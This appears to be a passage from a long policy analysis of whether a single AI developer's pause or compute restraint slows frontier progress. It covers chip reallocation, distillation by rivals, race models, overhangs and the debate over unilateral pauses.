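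Tadepalli's model, which treats labour as a separate input, has an exponent of 0.45 for compute. A comment on Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the same human researchers with a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast, which implies a similar exponent of 0.43. If AI did all the research, the AI researchers would need chips too, so the commenter expects the same cut to slow progress 3.5-fold, which implies an exponent of 0.78. The commenter's figures are based on judgement and a survey, not measurements.

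### Three developers

Let research speed equal the square root of compute, and let developers A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units. A halves its use. B and C take up the freed 25 units in proportion to their existing compute, so B gains 15 and C gains 10.

| | A's speed | B's speed | C's speed | Fastest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint (50, 30, 20) | 7.07 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 7.07 | 17.02 |
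| Freed compute moves (25, 45, 30) | 5.00 | 6.71 | 5.48 | 6.71 (−5%) | 17.19 (+1%) |
| Freed compute stays idle (25, 30, 20) | 5.00 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 (−23%) | 14.95 (−12%) |

When the compute moves, the sum rises slightly because compute is spread a little more evenly. The fastest rate falls because neither rival ends up with as much compute as A had. If A leaves the chips idle instead, the fastest rate falls by more than four times as much.

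The result depends on who gets the chips and who holds back. If B takes all 25 freed units, it has 55, and the fastest rate rises by 5% while the sum of the three rates falls by 1%. If C instead halves its use, and A and B share the ten freed units in proportion to their existing compute, A's rate rises by 6% and the sum falls by 3%.

Moving the compute makes B the faster developer, but B does not lead immediately because A starts with the best model. If A is ten points ahead on a scale where a speed of 7.07 means 7.07 points a month, B needs almost six months to overtake it. A year after the cut, the frontier has advanced 70 points, compared with 85 without restraint and 60 if the chips had stayed idle. The shortfall relative to no restraint is 17% over the first year and 11% over two years, and it gradually approaches the 5% in the table.

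### Other exponents

A higher exponent makes A's restraint more effective at slowing the fastest developer, whether or not the compute moves:

| Exponent | Compute moves: fastest rate | Compute moves: sum | Compute idle: fastest rate | Compute idle: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | −4% | +1% | −20% | −10% |
| 0.5 | −5% | +1% | −23% | −12% |
| 0.78 | −8% | +1% | −33% | −19% |
| 1 | −10% | 0% | −40% | −25% |

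The sum barely changes, whatever the exponent, as long as somebody uses the compute. The difference between moving the chips and leaving them idle grows if AI takes over more of the research and the exponent rises towards 0.78.

Compute may explain more of the recent progress than it seems to. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute as well. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for that extra compute.

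### A minimum scale

Under the square-root assumption, even a very small developer makes some progress, but frontier research may require a minimum amount of compute. Suppose the minimum for training a frontier model is 40 units. Before the cut, only A can train one, and after the compute moves, only B can. If the minimum is 48 units, no developer can train one after the cut, so frontier training stops even though all 100 units are in use. If the minimum is 25 units, the number of developers able to train one rises from two to three.

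The minimum compute needed for a single training run is probably too low to stop the leading developers. Kaplan reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A million H100s could perform that many in about three days.

Finding better methods may require more compute than using them. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed the history of language models and concluded that the most valuable new methods help mainly in large training runs. The team also tested several methods on a small model with 165 million parameters. Combining three methods that work at any scale cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.5. The team credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

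The commenter objects that researchers originally found the transformer and two other major advances in experiments of about 10^19 operations, which one H100 can run in a few hours. The team had also tested only one method of the kind that supposedly needs scale. On this view, a method can help little in a small experiment as long as researchers can predict from the results that it will help a lot in a large one.

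Davidson also expects scale to matter only moderately. In an example with invented numbers, a year's new methods look three times as efficient in a larger training run but 2.5 times as efficient at the previous year's scale. So a rival that takes over some of the leader's chips can probably do useful research with them even if it remains smaller.

### Duplicated research

Adding up the developers' speeds assumes that they never discover the same thing. Under the square-root rule, A could then speed up its research just by splitting in two, since two companies with 25 units each would have a combined speed of 10. In practice, the two companies would repeat much of each other's work.

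To allow for this, suppose the fastest developer would make some share of the other two developers' discoveries on its own, and call that share the overlap. With no overlap, moving the compute raises total progress by 1%. At an overlap of 31% the gain disappears, and at 50% total progress falls by 1%. If the overlap is complete, only the fastest developer's work counts, and the total falls by 5%. Real developers duplicate some of each other's work, so the 1% increase depends too much on low overlap to show that A's restraint would speed up the field.

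### How long less compute delays progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how capability would change if a developer's compute grew more slowly. It uses METR's time horizon as the measure of capability, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

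In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After some months, efficiency settles into growing λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, and 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, then

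growth of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If a one-off cut instead leaves a developer with half the compute it would otherwise have had, and that compute keeps growing at the old rate, the developer's progress eventually returns to the old rate too. It then reaches each level of capability after a delay equal to the time its compute takes to double, which is six months if compute grows fourfold a year.

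The model requires γ to stay constant as compute grows. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a method Ho and colleagues also used. After they adjusted for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between size and data, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within the two families. They estimated γ at about 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They don't consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and shows some sign of weaker returns for the largest models.

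They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Weaker returns at large scale would lengthen the delays further. In a version of the model that includes them, AI that can complete week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

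These delays depend on compute being the main limit on finding better methods. The model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%. Adding AI researchers could change the result much more. The forecasts also use data that end in 2025, before the faster progress that Cotra and Denain found in 2026.

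A 2026 analysis based on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model covers the period when AI does much of the research. It compares a developer whose compute stops growing at some milestone with one whose compute falls to a tenth at the same point and stays there. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. In the median case, the developer with a tenth of the compute takes about six times as long to reach a later milestone, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to eight times.

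At first, progress slows tenfold, because training adds only a tenth as much to the developer's best model. The developer keeps that model, however, and continues to find better methods, so each operation gradually adds more and the pace partly recovers. It doesn't recover fully because the developer has fewer experiments and AI researchers. With less training compute, it also needs better methods to reach the same capability, and those are harder to find. Under some simplifying assumptions,

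slowdown = 10^((a + d)/(1 + d)),

where a relates research effort to compute, and d describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a = 0.4 and d = 1.7, the slowdown is sixfold. If ideas never became harder to find, it would be 2.5-fold, and if they became harder very quickly, it would approach tenfold.

The analysis may understate the delay because it treats training as one continuous run. Developers sometimes start a new model from scratch, which is much slower with a tenth of the compute.

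The timing of a limit also matters. In a run of the same forecasting model with one forecaster's assumptions, stopping the growth of experiment and training compute at the start of 2027 delays the full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping that growth at the start of 2029 delays full automation by only about a year.

In all these calculations, nobody else gains the compute that the developer loses. If rivals take it, the delay at the frontier depends on how much compute the best-supplied rival then has.

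### Access and performance

Better methods and cheaper chips let every developer do more with the same money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of this change: an access effect, where more developers can reach a given level of performance because it becomes cheaper, and a performance effect, where the largest spenders can also advance because their budgets buy more performance.

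The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. CNAS, an American think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. But smaller developers don't necessarily catch up with the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if an improvement helps everyone equally.

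Both effects apply to the three developers. Suppose A, with 50 units, has just enough compute to train a model with some dangerous capability. All three developers' compute stays constant, and their algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues. B, with 30 units, can train such a model once efficiency has risen by a factor of 50/30, which takes 3.4 months.

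| | A | B | C | First developer has it | All three have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | now | 3.4 months | 6.1 months | now | 6.1 months |
| Freed compute moves | 4.6 months | 0.7 months | 3.4 months | 0.7 months | 4.6 months |
| Freed compute stays idle | 4.6 months | 3.4 months | 6.1 months | 3.4 months | 6.1 months |

If the compute moves, the capability first appears about three weeks later than it would have without restraint, but all three developers have it about six weeks sooner. If the compute stays idle, the capability first appears more than three months later, and neither B nor C gets it any earlier.

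In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to others the "critical period". Governments can use this period to prepare, for instance by having the leading developers' models find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that the gap between frontier developers and others could narrow if frontier developers put safety ahead of new capabilities. Moving the compute would narrow the gap further.

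Their model assumes that spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from better methods. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap between them and smaller developers. Publishing a model's weights removes the gap for that model. The gap also matters less once performance on a task reaches a ceiling, because a better model then brings little practical benefit. Smaller developers can then catch up on that task despite having less compute.

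### Which measure matters for which risk

Frontier capability is usually the best measure for the risk of losing control of an AI system, because the largest spenders are likely to develop the most dangerous capabilities first. In the three-developer example, moving the compute undoes most of what A's restraint could achieve at the frontier. The timing of the delay also matters. AI Futures Project considers extra time most valuable late in the process of AI improving AI, when more capable systems can help with safety research. But limiting research to a constant percentage of compute gains most of the extra time earlier.

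Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, is not enough on its own to measure frontier capability. Kaplan notes that it covers only the first phase of training. A rival that used the additional chips for reinforcement learning could become more capable with no change in its pretraining loss.

The risk of misuse depends more on how many developers can build a dangerous model and how careful the least careful one is. Moving compute to smaller developers can increase this risk even if the frontier slows down. Some dangerous capabilities need so little compute that neither restraint nor displacement would affect them much. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 needed. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon.

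Where AI systems compete directly, the gap in capability between developers can matter more than how capable any of them is. In financial trading, for example, a slightly faster system can take most of the profit. If a careful developer holds back and a careless one overtakes it, the careful developer may also lose the ability to defend others against the careless one's models.

The sum of research speeds matters most when developers publish their methods or others copy them quickly, because one developer's discoveries then help the rest. It is a poor guide to how much work AI systems can do. The number of copies of a model that can run at once rises roughly in proportion to compute, without the diminishing returns of research, so moving chips between developers with similar models leaves the total number of copies about the same. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*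 (2025), a shortage of compute limits how widely China can deploy AI and how many approaches its developers can try, even when their models are competitive. The total compute available to run capable models may therefore matter more for large-scale job losses or automated cyberattacks than either the frontier or the sum of research speeds.

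## Is the lost progress made up in ways other than moving chips?

Chips are only one link between AI developers, who also copy each other's methods, hire each other's researchers, and compete for the same customers and investors. Some of these links make one developer's restraint more effective, because its rivals have less to copy, while others partly offset it, because rivals gain customers or see a chance to take the lead. Hard evidence exists for only a few of these links. Developers have counted how often rivals query their models, and benchmarks measure how much skill a copied model keeps. Most of what researchers know about rivals' effort comes from game theory, and forecasts of what follows a pause rest on judgement and a few historical cases.

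### What followers take from leaders

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can still stay fairly close behind. Epoch AI looked at how such "compute-poor" laboratories do this. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Compute-poor laboratories can try to find better methods faster than the leaders do, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps them much more than it helps the leaders.

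Finding better methods probably doesn't make up the lost progress. A small laboratory can take more risks on unusual ideas, since it loses less when a training run fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

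Other groups can quickly reproduce a leader's methods. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put effort into it. However, even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on open Chinese models.

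Training on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, helps followers most. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. A developer using distillation pays for each answer once and can reuse it any number of times.

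A distilled copy loses some of the original's ability, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. Distillation doesn't remove the need for large-scale reinforcement learning, and leading developers can keep their best models private.

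Followers use distillation on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, puts the total at 44.8 million or more by adding a later campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. These counts all come from Anthropic, and they don't measure how much its rivals learned from the exchanges.

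How much they learned is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. SCSP acknowledges that benchmarks can't separate distillation from home-grown progress. On Epoch AI's capability index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. On a different index, the best American model scored 65 in early December 2026 and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to 祁 (2026), *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American large models pulled ahead again?"). Part of that gap comes from a redesign of the index in October. Under the previous version, the same Chinese model ranked fourth in the world.

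### How much followers slow down when the leader does

Imitation and distillation need something to copy. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. AI Futures Project cites this dependence as a reason to slow down within the United States even if China doesn't, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted.

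tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that pacing decisions should depend on what the gap would be during a slowdown, not on what it is today. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels.

A simple model shows why the division matters. Suppose a follower is six months behind and normally advances as fast as the leader. A share s of its progress is its own. The rest comes from copying, and shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

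6 × ln(1/s) / (1 − s) months.

From then on it has nobody to copy and continues at its own pace.

| Follower's own share of its progress | Time to catch up | Progress at the frontier during a two-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 18 months' worth |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 13.8 months' worth |
| 50% | 8.3 months | 7.8 months' worth |
| 20% | 12.1 months | 2.4 months' worth |

Without the halt, the frontier would have advanced by 24 months' worth of progress. AI Futures Project's estimate of a year fits the last row, where the follower does only a fifth of the work itself. But that estimate is a judgement, and other explanations could fit it just as well. China might also respond to an American halt by investing more.

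The effect is much weaker if only one of several leading developers holds back. Followers can then copy the others, and they switch quickly. SCSP reports that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. The leading models are also only about four months apart, so a follower doesn't lose much when it can no longer draw on one company's progress. The effect would be stronger if the developer holding back were well ahead, or if the others depended on its methods.

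A developer can also slow its followers without slowing itself, by keeping its best models private. If it instead trains less and uses the spare chips to serve more customers, it may help its followers by giving them cheaper access to its current model, although they will eventually learn less from each additional answer if the model isn't improving. AI Futures Project points out that if American companies raced ahead with poor security, China could steal very capable models soon after they were built. Slowing down while improving security might therefore leave the United States with a longer lead when it matters most.

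### Customers, staff and investors

A developer that trains less will eventually be selling older models than its rivals. This may not hurt it at first, and it may even gain customers by using its research chips to serve them. Once rivals' models are clearly better, customers have a reason to leave. *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts' analysis of what might follow a limit on training compute, describes a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue, investment, researchers and user data, which help a developer build the next model. When one developer holds back, its rivals keep these benefits and may take over some of its share.

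Suppose customers worth $5 billion a year switch to a rival, which spends half of that revenue on research compute. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys 1.25 billion H100-hours, or about 143,000 chips running all year. But the rival also needs chips to serve its new customers. If the supply of chips is fixed, any chips it adds for research must come from another user, so the money mostly changes who does the research. Over several years, the revenue can pay for new chips and data centres, and the customers' move then offsets more of the progress lost to the restraint.

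Researchers may also leave if they want to work on the most advanced models. In Tadepalli's model, research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55. If a tenth of one developer's researchers moved to an equally large rival, the rival would speed up by at most 5.4% and the developer would slow by at most 5.6%, leaving total progress about the same. The formula leaves out what the researchers know, which may be worth more to the rival than their labour. Some might move the other way because they prefer to work for a cautious company.

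If one developer slows down, the industry's prospects hardly change, and investors can fund its rivals instead. But a limit on every developer could make the whole industry less attractive to investors and to students choosing a career.

There are no good estimates of how many customers, researchers or investors a developer loses by holding back. The short pauses of 2026 are little help in estimating these losses, because Anthropic and OpenAI had more customers than they could serve.

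### When rivals speed up and when they ease off

A rival may respond to a developer's restraint by changing how fast it works or how many risks it takes, even if its chips, staff and money stay the same. Nobody can observe what the rival would have done without that restraint, so researchers have studied this mainly with models of races.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking fewer precautions makes a team faster. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

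When teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead. Suppose the leader has an advantage of Δ over the runner-up and chooses safety s. To win, the runner-up must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to compete as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

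The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition. If its lead is larger than e, it can take every precaution and still win.

Teams in this model can't choose to hold back, but it is easy to see what a loss of capability does. Let enmity be at its maximum of 1, and compare a leader that gives up 0.3 units of capability with a runner-up that does the same:

| | Leader's capability | Runner-up's capability | Winner's safety | Winner's score | Chance of disaster |
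|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1.6 | 1.0 | 60% | 1.0 | 40% |
| Leader holds back | 1.3 | 1.0 | 30% | 1.0 | 70% |
| Runner-up holds back | 1.6 | 0.7 | 90% | 0.7 | 10% |

If the score is a rough measure of speed, the leader's restraint doesn't slow the race, because the leader makes up the whole loss by taking fewer precautions. If the leader refused to cut precautions, the runner-up would win with a safety level just below 30%, which is no better. Restraint by the runner-up has the opposite effect, because the leader no longer has to hurry.

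The race also becomes safer on average when a team drops out. With maximum enmity between teams and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 67%. These results assume that one team wins everything and that taking precautions slows a team down.

In the later model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology and choose whether to use it early, with less understanding of the risks, or wait. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits. A hostile state that is fairly close acts early, because that is its only chance of winning. If it catches up completely, the risk falls again. A leader that slows down can therefore raise the risk by letting a distant rival come close, or lower it by letting a close rival draw level.

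In the laboratory study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If companies acted the same way, a leader that slowed down and behaved safely would give its rivals less reason to take risks. But the game was simplified, and its players didn't have billions of dollars at stake.

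Rivals may also ease off when one developer stops, because they gain less from advancing further. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Further progress at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The model assumes that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to advance, and may strengthen it. Suppose the firms divide a fixed market in proportion to their capability, and each further unit of capability at the frontier carries a 5% risk of disaster. If neither stops early, competition can take both to a capability of 10. If one stops at 4, the other stops at about 7.2, because by then it has 64% of the market and would gain little from more capability. One firm's restraint therefore lowers the frontier by more than a quarter. This result depends on the firm stopping permanently, so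 a six-week pause would give its rival much less reason to ease off.

Firms can slow down and speed up again in the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on λ, the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate:

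| Risk from racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a race that continues whatever happens |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, a firm that is slightly ahead does well by slowing down if its rival will later slow down too. If the rival will race whatever happens, slowing down temporarily gives the firm about 1.5% less than racing from the start. In both cases the rival goes at full speed until it has caught up, so the firm can't tell from its rival's first response to restraint what the rival will do later. Secret models make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival finds out.

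Together, these models suggest that a leader's restraint is most likely to make a rival race harder if the rival is close behind, hostile and sees little danger in continuing. A rival is most likely to ease off if it fears disaster or was racing mainly to avoid falling behind. None of the models estimates how AI companies respond in practice.

### Does a pause only store up progress?

A developer that holds back may also make up the lost progress itself. While it waits, chips improve, new methods appear and its unspent money accumulates. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. If the developer can use it all at once when the pause ends, its capability will jump.

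According to AI Impacts, a limit on training compute leads to unusually rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can then largely catch up to where they would have been. At one extreme, a developer can rejoin the original curve of progress at any time, so a one-year pause has no lasting effect. At the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so the developer stays a year behind. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

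Developers can catch up mainly by buying chips if a model trained in 2018 with GPT-4's compute would have been nearly as good as GPT-4. If it would have been much worse, they also need the methods and experience gained between 2018 and GPT-4.

Suppose a developer stops all capabilities research for a year but still quadruples its chips. If its algorithmic efficiency would have risen sixfold without the pause, its effective compute would have grown 24-fold. When it resumes research, it can use the additional chips immediately. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so the chips recover ln 4 / ln 24, or about 44%, of the missed progress. The other 56% depends on methods it has to discover or copy.

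Several things slow the return. A developer would probably do better at a training run of 10^28 operations if it had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. A developer that runs no experiments has no results to build on, and its researchers may have left. AI developers are major buyers of advanced chips, so if all of them paused, chipmakers would also have less money and less reason to improve their products.

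These obstacles are smaller for a developer that pauses alone. Its rivals keep buying chips, publishing methods and releasing models, and it can benefit from this when it returns. Progress lost in a partial pause is even easier to make up, which is why Lifland expected so little effect from Anthropic's delay in pretraining.

There is little historical evidence that technologies usually catch up after a pause. Several hundred graphs of past technological progress contain only one good example of an outside interruption followed by faster growth. That example is the land speed record, which barely rose between 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, drivers put them in cars, and the record rose very quickly for two years. It then stalled again, still slightly below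 its old trend.

Other apparent examples of catch-up have different explanations. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then caught up with its trend, but the cause of the delay was technical, since the next generation needed three improvements at once. The US Navy built aircraft carriers very quickly in the Second World War after years of treaty limits on warships, but the war would have caused a building boom even without those limits.

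The lack of examples is weak evidence about AI, since governments have rarely halted a technology completely and then allowed it again without restrictions. Biologists who paused some genetic experiments in 1974, for example, resumed them under strict guidelines. An AI company that holds back voluntarily can reverse that decision at any time. The land speed record also resembles a pause by one developer. Racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the engines kept improving while the record stood still. Chips and methods would likewise keep improving while one AI developer waited.

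Even if a developer eventually catches up completely, its capability is lower during the pause. Whether the delay is worth a jump in capability afterwards depends partly on how people use the time. AI Impacts and AI Futures Project both consider time most valuable when AI is close to becoming dangerous. A pause that ends in a sudden jump could use up time early and leave less at that stage.

The danger is greatest when many developers stop together and keep their chips. During a halt in training, companies could still generate data for later use, and their engineers could find cheaper ways to run existing models. AI Futures Project calls the unused compute that builds up under an international agreement "dry tinder", because it could fuel very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. In an earlier plan, the group proposed that countries be able to destroy each other's AI compute if an agreement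 collapsed.

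## Should one developer hold back if others do not?

Anthropic wants the world to be able to pause AI development, but it doubts that one company would achieve much by pausing alone. In June 2026 it warned that a lone slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers kept going (The Irish Times, 2026). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's view that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing public deliberation.

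By November this question divided people who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe. They disagree mainly about how other developers respond when one stops, and so about how much of the lost progress the others make up.

### The case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against lone pauses in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". By Alexander's definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA's supporters believe that a company worried about alignment must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. They also believe that the company's worried employees should quit, including alignment researchers, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if it expects other countries to race on.

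Alexander would prefer a pause that everyone joins, and calls any plan for one Plan A. Plan C covers everything else. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes how Plan C would work. The companies most concerned about alignment race to build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up. Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so careful companies that stop now would lose the lead they would need for Plan C.

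Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports Alexander with an economic argument. Monitoring and delays are expensive, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes an immediate halt less urgent. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.)

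Both arguments assume that less careful developers would soon make up whatever the careful ones gave up. If they would do this by taking over freed chips, then in a shortage a careful developer can also leave them fewer chips by renting more itself. A high displacement rate is therefore a reason for it to expand as well as a reason not to stop. But a developer can stop training and keep its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic probably did in 2026. Its rivals then gain time on it but no hardware.

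Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that a global pause is unlikely, but expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C, with some doubt about whether they would help or hurt. One of Mowshowitz's objections is that racing uses up time. The copying model from the previous section can give a rough estimate of this tradeoff. Suppose a careless follower is six months behind the leader and gets half of its progress by copying it. Dangerous AI is 24 months away at the leader's current pace, and the leader will stop when it gets there. The leader can speed up by 20%, which takes about 44% more research compute if speed grows with the square root of compute. Assume the follower copies more as the gap widens.

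| | Leader keeps its pace | Leader speeds up 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Leader reaches the dangerous level | 24 months | 20 months |
| Further time until the follower does | 8.3 months | 10.1 months |
| Total | 32.3 months | 30.1 months |

By speeding up, the leader loses four months of safety work at the start and gains less than two at the end. This is worthwhile only if a month of safety work with nearly dangerous models is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Plan C's supporters may well believe this, since the best models to study are the latest ones. If the follower copied nothing, the leader would gain back all four months at the end, and the total would be 30 months either way. The case for racing ahead is therefore weaker when rivals depend more on the leader's work.

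Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the premise that the people following Plan C are the good guys. In many conflicts, both sides have good reason to think they are right, and he doubts that AI is an exception. If the plan is for careful companies to race, then every company that considers itself careful has the same reason to race. Felstead observes that each frontier developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

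*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that Plan C was never the first choice. Alexander would like governments and companies to agree on a mutual pause or, failing that, the companies most concerned about alignment to arrange one, but accepts that they may fail to do so. Racing now makes such a pause more valuable by giving the careful companies more time to use, but each of them has to trust the others to stop when stopping means giving up the most.

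### A pause that can end

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Irving (2026) replies that Alexander's essay argues against a weak version of the idea, and that Alexander admits this deep in the essay. Irving defends a limited or conditional pause. A frontier developer would announce that it has stopped capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. It would resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause.

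The company would define the pause itself. It knows how its teams and projects fit together, so it can stop some of them with less disruption than it would face under a definition negotiated with other companies. It could then work with companies and governments to make the definition stricter and more compatible with what others are doing.

Irving allows for a pause that covers only frontier training runs, or one that also covers small experiments meant to improve capabilities. The broader pause would reduce total capability far more. Lifland expected little from Anthropic's delay because it covered only pretraining. However, the broader pause would be harder for outsiders to check, since a small experiment looks much like other work on the same chips.

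Moving staff to products also helps reduce displacement, because they can find uses for the chips that training no longer needs, giving the company less reason to release them. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving pointed to a large "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if nobody trained new ones. If so, a developer could keep its chips in use through quite a long pause.

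The option to resume limits what the company can lose. Suppose a pause that rivals join would delay the frontier by 12 months. If rivals don't join, a company that has committed to a year's pause regardless of what they do loses 12 months relative to them, while one that tries a two-month pause first loses two. If the company values a month of delay at the frontier as much as a month of its own position, the one-year commitment is worthwhile only if rivals are at least 50% likely to join, and the two-month trial only if they are at least 14% likely to. Rivals also have less to gain from ignoring the trial, because they can't count on the company staying paused while they take a permanent lead.

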